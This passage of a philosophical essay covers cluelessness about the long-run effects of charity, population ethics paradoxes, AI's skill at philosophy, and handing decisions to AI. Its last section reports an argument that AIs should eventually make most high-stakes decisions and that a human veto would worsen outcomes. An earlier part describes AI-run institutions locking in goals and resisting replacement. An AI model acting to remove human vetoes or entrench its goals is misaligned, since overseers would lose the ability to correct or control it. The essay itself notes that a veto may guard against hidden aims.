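People who use ranges of probabilities can also behave oddly. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you think the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But each bet has an expected value between −$5 and +$10, so the maximality rule lets you refuse the first and then refuse the second. Someone who assigned rain a single probability, whatever it was, would accept at least one.

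Forecasting tournaments also support using single probabilities over ranges. People asked about unfamiliar elections or treaties usually give one probability, and their answers are better than chance. A forecaster who would say only "between 10% and 60%" would turn down many profitable bets.

The objection to a single estimate is that it would be arbitrary. Another donor with the same evidence might say 49.5%, which makes giving worth −9, and keep her money. The two donors would make opposite choices because of a one-percentage-point difference that neither could defend.

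The philosopher Richard Chappell doesn't accept this objection. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he argues that the evidence may support an exact probability even if nobody can say how to find it. He grants that it is often extremely hard to know what would be best. But cluelessness is the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated, and he thinks it is far too early to conclude that.

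Chappell also suggests that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to be good in the long run. He compares this to expecting the future to resemble the past. If he is right, even a very weak tendency, such as a 50.5% chance of being good in the long run, would make the donation worthwhile. But no study could confirm such a weak tendency, because nobody knows the total long-run effects of even one act. A researcher would need to know them for nearly 80,000 independent acts to have an 80% chance of telling 50.5% from 50%.

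Chappell's clearest example is nuclear war, which he thinks we can reasonably expect to be bad overall. A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who believes the opposite, perhaps because the survivors would become more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust one of them over the other. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same about any belief, even the belief that the past is a guide to the future, and that people ultimately have to judge which claims are credible. The commenter replied that experience has tested some instincts and not others. People who thought it was safe to jump off cliffs died, so we have reason to trust our instincts about cliffs, but nothing similar has corrected our instincts about what happens over a million years.

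Chappell's answer is convincing for nuclear war, where the harm would be vast and last for generations. It is less convincing for bed nets, where there are serious arguments on both sides about many of the later effects of saving a child's life.

### Consequences that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the donor's situation is worse than described so far, because she is unsure what might happen as well as how likely it is. He developed this argument in a series of essays in 2025 and summarised it in *Cluelessness* (2026). Some consequences of a donation have never occurred to anyone, and others have occurred to people only in outline. "Humanity settles other planets", for instance, covers both wonderful and dreadful futures, so nobody can give it a definite value. DiGiovanni calls both kinds of ignorance unawareness.

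The argument has three premises. To prefer one act because of its total consequences, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason. And our picture is too coarse, whichever two acts we compare. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on these grounds. According to DiGiovanni, someone can still have good reasons to be honest or compassionate, so it doesn't follow that nothing matters.

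One reply is that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that when we discover a new consequence, we also learn something about those we haven't discovered yet, which breaks the symmetry. A run of unpleasant surprises, for example, would suggest that more are coming.

He also argues that such surprises have often reversed people's conclusions. Asked for a clear example in an online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (July 2026), he offered campaigns to eat less beef. Many people who cared about animals thought these were plainly good. But someone who gives up beef may eat chicken instead, and one cow provides as much meat as more than a hundred chickens. The campaigns might therefore increase the number of animals that suffer on farms.

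The person who had asked wasn't persuaded, because he remembered people discussing the beef problem years earlier. In his experience, effective altruists used to talk constantly about finding new considerations that would change everything, but since about 2016 they had mostly refined the old ones. DiGiovanni replied that people may have known about a risk in outline but underestimated it because they didn't know how it would happen. Another reader pointed out that a decade or two is a short time. Chinese alchemists looking for an elixir of eternal life discovered gunpowder, and they could hardly have guessed what armies would do with it.

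In August 2026 the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) to invite objections to DiGiovanni's argument. People submitted 76 essays. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, found the best ones promising but said their own minds hadn't changed much.

The essay *The Train to Arbitraryland* asks when our understanding is too coarse for us to trust a best guess. Changing jobs also has unforeseen consequences, but hardly anyone thinks people should stop comparing jobs because of them. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks this happens when people try to do the most good for the whole universe, but not in most of daily life. This standard is reasonable, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

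### Could a superintelligence narrow the range?

A superintelligence could probably settle much of what Greaves finds uncertain about the next few decades. Existing studies disagree about whether saving children's lives raises the population. Some compare countries and others follow families, and Mogensen says each method has weaknesses. A better analyst with more data might well resolve the disagreement. A superintelligence could also design trials, for instance by randomly choosing which regions receive bed nets first and then tracking family size for thirty years.

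A superintelligence couldn't trace which particular people would exist in 2500 because of one bed net. It wouldn't need to, because these are simple effects, which give it no reason to favour one act over another. Complex effects involve tendencies, such as whether larger populations invent more, which are easier to predict than single events for the same reason that climate is easier to predict than weather.

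The later links in the chain are harder to predict. Whether faster innovation makes extinction more or less likely depends on technologies that don't exist yet, and humanity has only one history to learn from. DiGiovanni doubts that skill at forecasting a few years ahead would carry over to such questions, even if AI greatly improved it. He allows that a sufficiently advanced AI might get around the problem, but adds "Maybe not." Some relevant facts might be inaccessible to any mind, such as what happens in parts of the universe whose signals can't reach us.

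More evidence also narrows a range only if the starting range leaves out stubborn views. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and your range includes the view of someone who is as confident of tails as if she had seen 1,000 tails and no heads. After 100 tosses that all land heads, she still gives heads a probability of only about 9%. If your starting range includes people even more stubborn than her, without limit, no number of tosses will raise the bottom of the range much above zero. A superintelligence would have to decide which starting views to include, and, as with the two advisers on school closures, extra computing power wouldn't obviously help it decide.

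New information can even widen a range of probabilities. Suppose you toss a fair coin without looking at the result, so your probability for heads is 50%. Your probability that a donation will turn out well is between 40% and 60%. An honest oracle then tells you only that the coin landed heads if the donation will turn out well, and tails if it won't. Your probability for heads is now between 40% and 60% too, while your probability for the donation hasn't changed.

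A superintelligence could probably narrow the range of possible effects a great deal within a lifetime and somewhat within a few centuries. Whether that would settle the donor's choice depends on how much of the total effect comes later.

### Agents with vast aims

If cluelessness comes from caring about the whole future, it should affect machines as well as donors. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, an August 2026 contribution to the forum debate, considers whether a realistic machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible, anywhere and at any time, would be clueless too. AI researchers often argue that agents with almost any ambitious goal would want to learn, survive and acquire resources, since these help with most goals. If such a machine could justify learning before it acts, an altruist presumably could too.

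DiGiovanni isn't sure that even learning is safe. Someone who spends an evening studying which causes matter most may become excited about a project that does more harm than what she would have done otherwise. The forum post argues that this is too pessimistic. Learning sometimes goes wrong in every field, and nothing about impartial altruism seems to make that more likely.

An ideal agent would already have thought of every possibility, so unawareness couldn't make it clueless. It could still be clueless if the evidence supported a range of starting probabilities rather than a single one, a possibility DiGiovanni leaves open. A realistic superintelligence would have thought of far more possibilities than we have, but some consequences would still surprise it.

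Unlike the donor, the paperclip machine can stay around and correct its mistakes. If a new factory reduced the supply of metal, the machine could close it. It needs to forecast only as far as its next chance to act, like the pinball player with a magnet. The donor gives once and never sees the consequences two hundred years later. A superintelligence that kept managing the world on her behalf could remove much of her cluelessness, but it would do so by controlling the future rather than by predicting what her gift would do.

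### Effects that fade

Cluelessness is a serious problem for the donor only if the long-run effects are large compared with the near benefit. In the example, they were a thousand times as large. If they are three times as large, the long-run effect is +3 or −3. When the chance of +3 is between 40% and 60%, the expected value of giving is between 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and 1 + 0.6 = +1.6, so she should give. With those probabilities, giving has a positive expected value whenever the long-run effect is less than five times the near benefit.

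Greaves's argument about conception shows that different people will exist in the future because of the gift, but not that their lives will be systematically better or worse. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that long-run effects dominate the expected value of only a few of the choices people face. One of his reasons is that the probability of a long-run effect may fall faster than its size grows. He makes an exception for searching the sky for asteroids that could hit the Earth.

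Economic history gives him some support. Economists have published many studies in which events from centuries ago, such as the slave trade, still seem to affect the same places today. Morgan Kelly (2019) re-examined 27 of these studies. In most of them, random numbers that varied smoothly across the map explained the modern data at least as well as the historical cause did. Some old events surely still matter, but the evidence for such effects is weaker than it looked.

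A simple model shows how fast an effect can fade. Two countries are identical except that one has just passed a good law. Each year, a country with the law has a small chance of repealing it, and a country without it has the same chance of adopting it. The difference between the two countries' chances of having the law starts at 100 percentage points, and each year it shrinks by a fraction equal to twice the yearly chance of a change.

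| Yearly chance of a change | Difference after 100 years | Difference after 1,000 years | Total effect, in years of full difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 points | Almost none | 50 |
| 0.1% | 82 points | 14 points | 500 |
| 0.0001% | Nearly 100 points | 99.8 points | 500,000 |

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney used a more detailed model of this sort to compare spending money on preventing extinction with spending it on people alive today. He assumed a constant yearly chance that some outside event would wipe out whatever difference the money had made. Preventing extinction often had the higher expected value, but under some assumptions only because of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Many people are reluctant to base a decision on such a chance.

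### Lock-in

The last row of the table describes lock-in, a state of the world that persists for a very long time once reached. Lock-in makes some of the distant future predictable, because a forecaster who knows that something has stopped changing doesn't have to work out how it will change later. In the last row, knowing that a country has the law today is almost enough to predict whether it will have it in a thousand years, whereas in the first row it barely helps.

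Extinction is the clearest case. Nobody can describe human politics a million years from now, but if humans die out this century, there will be no human politics then. So a forecaster of the distant future only has to predict which lasting state will arrive, and that may happen within decades. Asteroid searches do well in Thorstad's analysis because astronomers can calculate many orbits a century ahead, and a large enough impact could cause human extinction.

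Other lasting states might depend on AI. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years. The goals of human institutions change because members die and their successors reinterpret the rules. Software can keep exact copies of its goals and compare them regularly to correct errors, and a powerful enough institution run by such software could resist attempts to replace it. If an institution like this took over, knowing its aims would help more in predicting the year 10,000 than studying today's trends.

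Lock-in gives people who work directly on a lasting outcome something they can predict. But it makes the donor's decision harder, because it brings back the enormous stakes that fading had removed. A bed net might slightly change the chance of a good or bad lock-in, and there are still reasons to expect either effect, since a thousand extra children might include someone who helps to prevent a dictatorship or someone who helps to found one.

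People can even dispute whether an asteroid search does good or harm. In the reply to Chappell, the commenter suggested that human extinction might be good because aliens with better values could take our place. That is far-fetched, but a more ordinary doubt is hard to dismiss. A superintelligence might predict that deflecting an asteroid would allow a trillion more people to live, with lives worth living but not especially happy. People who accepted that forecast would still disagree about whether those lives would make the world better, because that is a question about values.

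## Population ethics: would greater intelligence settle a question of value?

The dispute about the asteroid belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It is a good test of what intelligence can settle, because we can suppose that a superintelligence has already worked out everything that will happen in two possible futures and that nobody doubts its forecast. The futures differ in population and in welfare, which is how good a life is for the person living it. A life at a welfare level of 0 is on the border of being worth living. In future A, 10 billion people live at a level of 100. In future Z, 10 trillion people live at a level of 1, so their lives are only just worth living, perhaps because small pleasures slightly outweigh the troubles.

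On the total view, the future with the larger sum of welfare is better. The sum is 10 billion × 100 = 1 trillion in A and 10 trillion × 1 = 10 trillion in Z, so Z is better. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some fixed level, and a life below that level makes the world worse even if it is worth living. If the level is 5, A is worth 10 billion × (100 − 5) = 950 billion and Z is worth 10 trillion × (1 − 5) = −40 trillion, which is much worse than a future with nobody in it. On the average view, the future with the higher average welfare is better.

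| View | Value of A | Value of Z | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | Z |
| Critical level of 5 | 950 billion | −40 trillion | A |
| Average | 100 | 1 | A |

The ranking flips when the critical level reaches about 0.9. Two people who agree about everything that happens in both futures will disagree about which is better if one sets the level at 0 and the other at 1. A superintelligence could help them understand what life in Z is like. For instance, it could correct the common mistake of picturing lives at welfare 1 as miserable, when miserable lives would score below 0. But no observation of either future would show them which critical level is right.

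### Parfit's paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that a future like Z is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) gives his formulation: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit wanted to reject this, as most people do, but he found that it follows from principles that look as obvious as the judgment that it is false.

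A version of his argument uses a third future, A+. The 10 billion people from A live at a welfare level of 101 instead of 100, and another 9.99 trillion people live on distant planets at a level of 0.5. A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Z has the same number of people as A+, but its total welfare is 10 trillion instead of about 6 trillion, and everyone has an equal share. So Z seems better than A+, and it follows that Z is better than A.

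These four claims therefore can't all be true:

1. An outcome gets better if everyone in it gains and extra people with lives worth living join them.
2. Of two populations of the same size, the one with more total welfare is better if everyone in it has an equal share.
3. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. A is better than Z.

No mind, however intelligent, will find a theory that keeps all four claims. Someone who holds the total view gives up claim 4. Someone with a critical level of 5 gives up claim 1, because each extra life at 0.5 counts as −4.5. Someone else might give up claim 2, because 10 billion people lose wonderful lives in the move from A+ to Z while everyone else gains only half a unit. A few philosophers even give up claim 3.

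### Arrhenius's theorems

One might hope to escape by simply accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that make this less comfortable. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive results. Later he found weaker conditions that still conflict. Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, uses five, none of which says that A is better than Z. Roughly, they are:

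- **Egalitarian Dominance.** Of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and each is better off than anyone in the other.
- **Non-Elitism.** Gains to enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one better-off person.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight gain to one person can't outweigh a loss of nearly everything by a large enough number of others.
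- **Weak Non-Sadism.** Some group of bad lives is so bad that adding it is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many they are.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The total view conflicts with the last condition. A billion people in torment at −100 subtract 100 billion from the total, and 10 trillion people at 1 add 10 trillion. The sum is 9.9 trillion, so on the total view this future is better than A, a result that Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

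A critical level of 5 avoids that result but conflicts with Weak Non-Sadism. Adding the billion tormented people lowers total value by 105 billion, while adding 27 billion people at welfare 1 lowers it by 27 billion × 4 = 108 billion. It would then be better to create the tormented people than the 27 billion whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion. The average view has a similar problem. If ten people live in hell at −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average to −95 and so counts as an improvement.

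In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) says that his theorem challenges "the very existence" of an acceptable theory. Philosophers found a gap in such proofs, which assume that a finite number of slight steps down can lead from an excellent life to a drab one. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Teruji Thomas uses a short argument to show the role of these steps. If a population at any welfare level is no better than some larger population one small step lower, then 10 billion lives at 100 are no better than some larger number at 99, which are no better than a still larger number at 98, and so on down to lives barely worth living.

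If no series of small steps leads from excellent lives to drab ones, because some excellent lives are incomparably better, a theory can meet all of Arrhenius's conditions. But Thornley showed in 2021 that the conflict returns when we compare acts with more than one possible result, as all real acts have.

A superintelligence would find hidden assumptions faster than we do, and it might prove that no remaining way of reconciling the principles works. People could check its proofs by machine. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura that already uses Lean to check formalised philosophical arguments. But Lean can only confirm that the principles conflict, and people would still have to decide which one to give up.

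### What two minds learn from the same contradiction

A mind that learns some of its beliefs conflict gains evidence about each of them. Suppose two AIs each assign probabilities to Parfit's four claims, then learn from his argument that at least one claim is false. If exactly one is false and each AI had treated the four as independent, the chance it should give that a particular claim is the false one is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability it first gave that claim.

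| Claim | First AI's starting confidence | Chance it is the false one | Second AI's starting confidence | Chance it is the false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adding good lives while everyone gains | 90% | 26% | 70% | 71% |
| 2. More welfare, equally shared | 95% | 12% | 95% | 9% |
| 3. Better than better is better | 99% | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| 4. A is better than Z | 80% | 59% | 90% | 18% |

The first AI now thinks that Z is probably better than A, while the second still thinks that A is better and gives up claim 1. Both have reasoned correctly. Like the two advisers on school closures, they started from different priors. A large enough trial would have led the advisers to agree, but no trial can provide evidence about these four claims.

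A superintelligence might have better starting confidences than ours. People are bad at imagining large numbers, so our sense that A is better than Z may come partly from failing to grasp how many lives 10 trillion is. A mind without that weakness might find Z less repugnant. But many who reject the Repugnant Conclusion say they understand the number and still think no number of drab lives would be enough. If they do understand it, correcting the bias won't change their minds.

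Human experts disagree even about much more basic questions. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, about 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% consequentialism. In the same survey, 62% favoured moral realism and 26% favoured its denial, anti-realism.

Disagreement among philosophers is poor evidence that population ethics has no answer, since experts also disagreed about the Unique Games Conjecture before OpenAI's proof. It is more troubling that the proofs in population ethics have left philosophers free to give up different principles, whereas OpenAI's proof ended the disagreement about the conjecture.

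### Could an AI find the right answer anyway?

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This is a personal judgement, with no date for when it might happen. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AIs that miss the right answers will probably still come closer to them than humans do.

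The main argument for optimism is that people already know many things they can't check. We know that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe, and that the world didn't come into being five minutes ago with fake evidence of its age. Evolution selected us for having children, but it gave us a general ability to reason that also works for philosophy. Developers could aim much more directly at philosophical skill. Philosophy also needs no laboratories, so progress could be fast once AIs are good at it.

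One might reply that an AI that feels nothing couldn't see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs learn many human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AIs for moral reflection if that turned out to be necessary.

None of this shows that a superintelligence would automatically be good at philosophy, and Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether it would be. The main reason for doubt is that reasoning may only make a mind's beliefs more coherent. A mind that starts with wrong beliefs and reflects carefully may end up with wrong beliefs that no longer contradict each other. If there is a correct ranking of A and Z, at least one of the AIs in the table above must have done this.

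The essay therefore describes two plans for doing better. The first is a ladder of evaluators. Most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, just as many readers can see that Parfit is brilliant without being able to match him. So human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would train the AIs to score higher. Once these AIs were better philosophers than their graders, they would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward skill, not agreement with their own views. Several ladders could run separately, and where the AIs at the top agreed, people would have some reason to trust them.

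The ladder works only if each generation can judge minds that are better than its own. If each has a 97% chance of passing on a sound standard, the chance that the standard is still sound after 20 generations is about 54% (0.97²⁰), unless later graders notice and correct earlier mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog worries instead that the ideal follower of Kant may be just as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. Ladders that reward skill could then produce ever better arguments for both views. The essay's reply is that people do have substantive philosophical knowledge, so greater skill must lead people toward some answers over others. Such knowledge is plausible for the claim that the world is older than five minutes, but much less so for the critical level.

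The second plan comes from Carl Shulman, who also suggested that rival parties train their own advisers. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs, which the essay calls epistemic constitutions. One AI might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. Developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the AIs that did best about ethics and trust their answers, perhaps after combining the views of several.

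This is the more promising plan, because it relies on a record of success rather than a judge's taste. But the test can only distinguish between constitutions that give different answers to checkable questions. Suppose two constitutions differ only in how far they trust a strong feeling that A is better than Z. They would score the same on every physics problem and forecast, but disagree about population ethics. Dominitz and Manski's survey had the same limitation, since even perfect data on the households that answered were no evidence about the others.

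Shulman could reply that intuitions have a track record. Most experts felt that the Riemann hypothesis and the 3SUM hypothesis were true, and they were right about the first and wrong about the second. An AI could learn from thousands of such cases when to trust a strong hunch. Nobody can check whether hunches about the value of lives go wrong in the same way as hunches about numbers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right answer in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but doubts that anyone has a better method.

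### How today's AI does at philosophy

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues ask models to judge philosophical arguments, which can be done without knowing the answers to the underlying questions. Nobody can say for certain whether utilitarianism is true, but experts can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good.

One item in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the moral claim enters with the second premise. Three experts gave the objection an overall score between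 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave it 0.9.

Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with two others. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other consists of questions about decision theory. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. The researchers put the highest realistic score at about 91, because experts disagree when they rate arguments. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

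Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the scored questions on the decision-theory test, which cover what follows from a given theory or situation. The test also has questions about a model's attitudes, which Epoch AI notes are unscored because they have no objectively correct answers. One concerns Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind an open box that holds $1,000. Should you take both boxes or just the closed one? In the PhilPapers Survey, 39% of philosophers favoured taking both and 31% favoured taking one. So AI has nearly mastered the part of decision theory with agreed answers, but the test can't measure its progress on questions that divide experts. Similarly, an AI that preferred A and an AI that preferred Z could both get full marks for consistency.

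The results give mixed evidence about whether skill carries over from checkable subjects to philosophy. Models that were better in general were also better at judging arguments, as one would expect if philosophical ability comes with general intelligence. But in 2025, letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference and sometimes lowered its score. Cooper and colleagues guessed that this was because developers had trained such reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding. If they are right, that is a reason for caution about Shulman's plan, although newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

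Better prompting can also reveal more ability. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that even some smaller models do well at moral reasoning when researchers prompt them properly.

Philosophers may have trouble agreeing on what AI has achieved. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a three-year study of 16 philosophers. As they got to know AI better, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuine philosophy. They may have seen more clearly what was missing, or they may have changed their standard to exclude what AI could already do. Either way, the bottom rung of the ladder needs human graders with a stable standard.

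The AI Philosophy Competition will soon offer a direct comparison. It invited essays written mainly by AI, and its judges include Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, whose work on the long-run future came up in the previous section. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the judges lean towards technical areas of philosophy, where AI might do better. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI.

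### Would people accept the answer?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is much less hopeful than the guest essay. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would eventually arrive at the correct moral view and also want to act on it, even if everyone had superintelligent advisers and no disaster intervened.

One objection is that people already agree on a lot, since almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for nearly any goal, so agreement on them may hide deeper differences. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. With advanced technology, the first might want to turn people into beings who feel constant bliss and want almost nothing, which the second would consider a disaster.

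People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whatever directions they chose. After a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction puts them far apart.

Past moral progress doesn't reassure Moorhouse and MacAskill either. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and won allies. The people who would exist in Z but not in A can't campaign for their own existence.

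If moral realism is true, there may be a correct answer for everyone to find, but it will probably strike most people as strange. Suppose a superintelligence discovers that Z is better than A, and that people ought to give up their comfortable civilisation to bring Z about. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely believe this without feeling some pull to act on it. If they are right, people might prefer not to find out. Others think that someone can accept a moral truth and remain unmoved, as many people do when they agree that they should give more to charity. On either theory, the correct view may not change what people do.

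If moral realism is false, there is no strange truth to discover, but we also lose the reason to expect agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ethics as full of "free parameters", settings that nothing outside us fixes. The critical level is one example. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure must agree on which experiences are the most valuable, out of a vast range that no human has yet had. They must also choose how to reflect, and different choices could lead them to different answers, as with Nadia's two reading orders.

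The argument about anti-realism is the stronger of the two. The argument about realism concerns what people would do, and it leaves open that a superintelligence could settle the question for itself and explain the answer. People might also be moved by a truth they first found strange. The idea that a king and a slave have equal moral worth would have seemed bizarre to most people through most of history, and many have since risked their lives for it. Still, Moorhouse and MacAskill are surely right that advice often fails to move people. They imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

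Bentham's Bulldog disagrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill less than their conclusions suggest. The guest essay gives a 60% chance that AI would be able to find the answers, and such an AI could exist in a world where few people want to follow it.

### Extending human concepts

Carlsmith, whose doubts about idealised values came up earlier, now works at Anthropic and has a different aim for AI. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he describes much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. People learned to use the word "better" for choices that affect those who already exist, usually a few at a time. Comparing A with Z applies the word to a very different case. There may be no objectively correct way to extend it, but people can still care that it is extended in a way they would endorse after reflection, which Carlsmith calls human-like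 philosophy.

If he is right that ethics depends partly on human psychology, teaching it to an AI may be less like teaching physics than like bringing someone up in a culture. He expects a superintelligence could learn it, since it would know better than we do how humans would extend their concepts. The harder problem is making sure that it reasons as humans would, rather than in some way it finds more natural.

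Checking this is especially hard in ethics because nobody eventually learns whether they were right, as forecasters do. People can see that opinion has shifted or settled, but not whether the new consensus is right. Carlsmith adds that people might extend the same concept differently even after careful reflection, so somebody must also decide whose version the AI should follow.

He doesn't think that people must solve population ethics before they build advanced AI. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on. The danger is a mistake that becomes permanent. One of his examples is an early decision about how to colonise space, which could determine whether the future looks more like A or more like Z.

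### Options that rival views can accept

Many decisions don't require a choice between A and Z. Suppose that 11 billion people would live at 95 under one climate policy, and 10 billion would live at 90 under another. The first has the higher total and the higher average, and it also scores higher with a critical level of 5, by 990 billion to 850 billion. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that all the main theories agree on a climate policy in this way, in which case the paradoxes would make no practical difference to the choice of policy.

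Even where the views conflict, a superintelligence might find a compromise, as it might for Maria and Tom. Suppose the resources needed for Z could instead support 1.5 trillion people at a level of 6. Total welfare would be 9 trillion, only a tenth less than in Z. With a critical level of 5, this future is worth 1.5 trillion × (6 − 5) = 1.5 trillion, compared with 950 billion for A and −40 trillion for Z. People who hold either view would rank it above A, so they could agree to aim for it, though someone who cares about average welfare would still object.

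Groups with different values could also trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a millionaire who buys most of the surviving coins with Julius Caesar's portrait because he wants them more than their owners do. People with common-sense values might keep the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to people who want to maximise total welfare, so each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of compromise is the most likely route to a very good future, though far from a certain one.

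The division of galaxies works when neither group minds what the other does with its share. It wouldn't satisfy people with a critical level of 5, because they consider a distant galaxy full of lives at welfare 1 as bad as a nearby one. They would have to pay the others to create fewer, happier people. That gives a third group, which cares about neither view, a reason to threaten to create lives at welfare 1 unless it gets paid too. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that such threats may be hard to prevent, and that if groups carry some of them out, the future could be worse than nothing.

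## Whether to hand major decisions to AI

Governments and AI companies have begun to decide how much to leave to AI, and the best answer depends partly on which questions greater intelligence can settle. If a superintelligence could easily tell which of two distant futures is better, people would have a reason to put off major decisions until it can advise them, and perhaps to let it decide. If it found the question as open as we do, people would gain little by waiting and would still have to argue and decide for themselves.

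Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over decisions when they let AIs make choices without human approval. They hand over trust when they rely on AIs not to harm them, even though the AIs could do so seriously. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations has handed over decisions but not much trust, because staff can switch the software off. A president who signs every order herself, but whose army runs entirely on one company's AI, has kept the decisions and handed over a great deal of trust.

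### The case for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. One reason given is that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim directly at honesty and compassion, whereas evolution was not directed at making people good. Another is that AIs could be more competent at decisions future leaders may face, such as how to divide up resources in space or guard against weapons that a small group could build.

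The third reason is speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. This argument applies even if AI doesn't find hard questions easy, because an AI that judged no better than Kennedy but thought a thousand times faster would still have an advantage.

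Bentham's Bulldog thinks taking advice from AI would not be enough, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. If a superintelligence said that wild animal suffering was an enormous problem, most people probably wouldn't care. Keeping a human veto would also make decisions worse, just as a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make him lose more games.

The chess comparison depends on everyone agreeing that Carlsen is trying to win and being able to look up his results. If an AI were secretly working against the goal it was given, a human veto might be the only protection.

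The essay therefore sets conditions for a handover. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, and should find them better at philosophy than the best humans. The AIs should have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values for good reasons, and they shouldn't want to lock in their current ones. They should be far more intelligent than people before they make most decisions. They should also have done well at something less important, such as running a company, and then spent time advising humans on high-stakes choices. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that today's models aren't coherent enough.

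The essay also compares three kinds of future. In the best, people and AIs use the world's resources according to the correct values. In a compromise future, they follow a mixture of reasonable moral views. In an unguided future, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge, nobody directs events according to any particular view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise future is less than a tenth as good as the best future, and the unguided future less than a tenth as good as the compromise.

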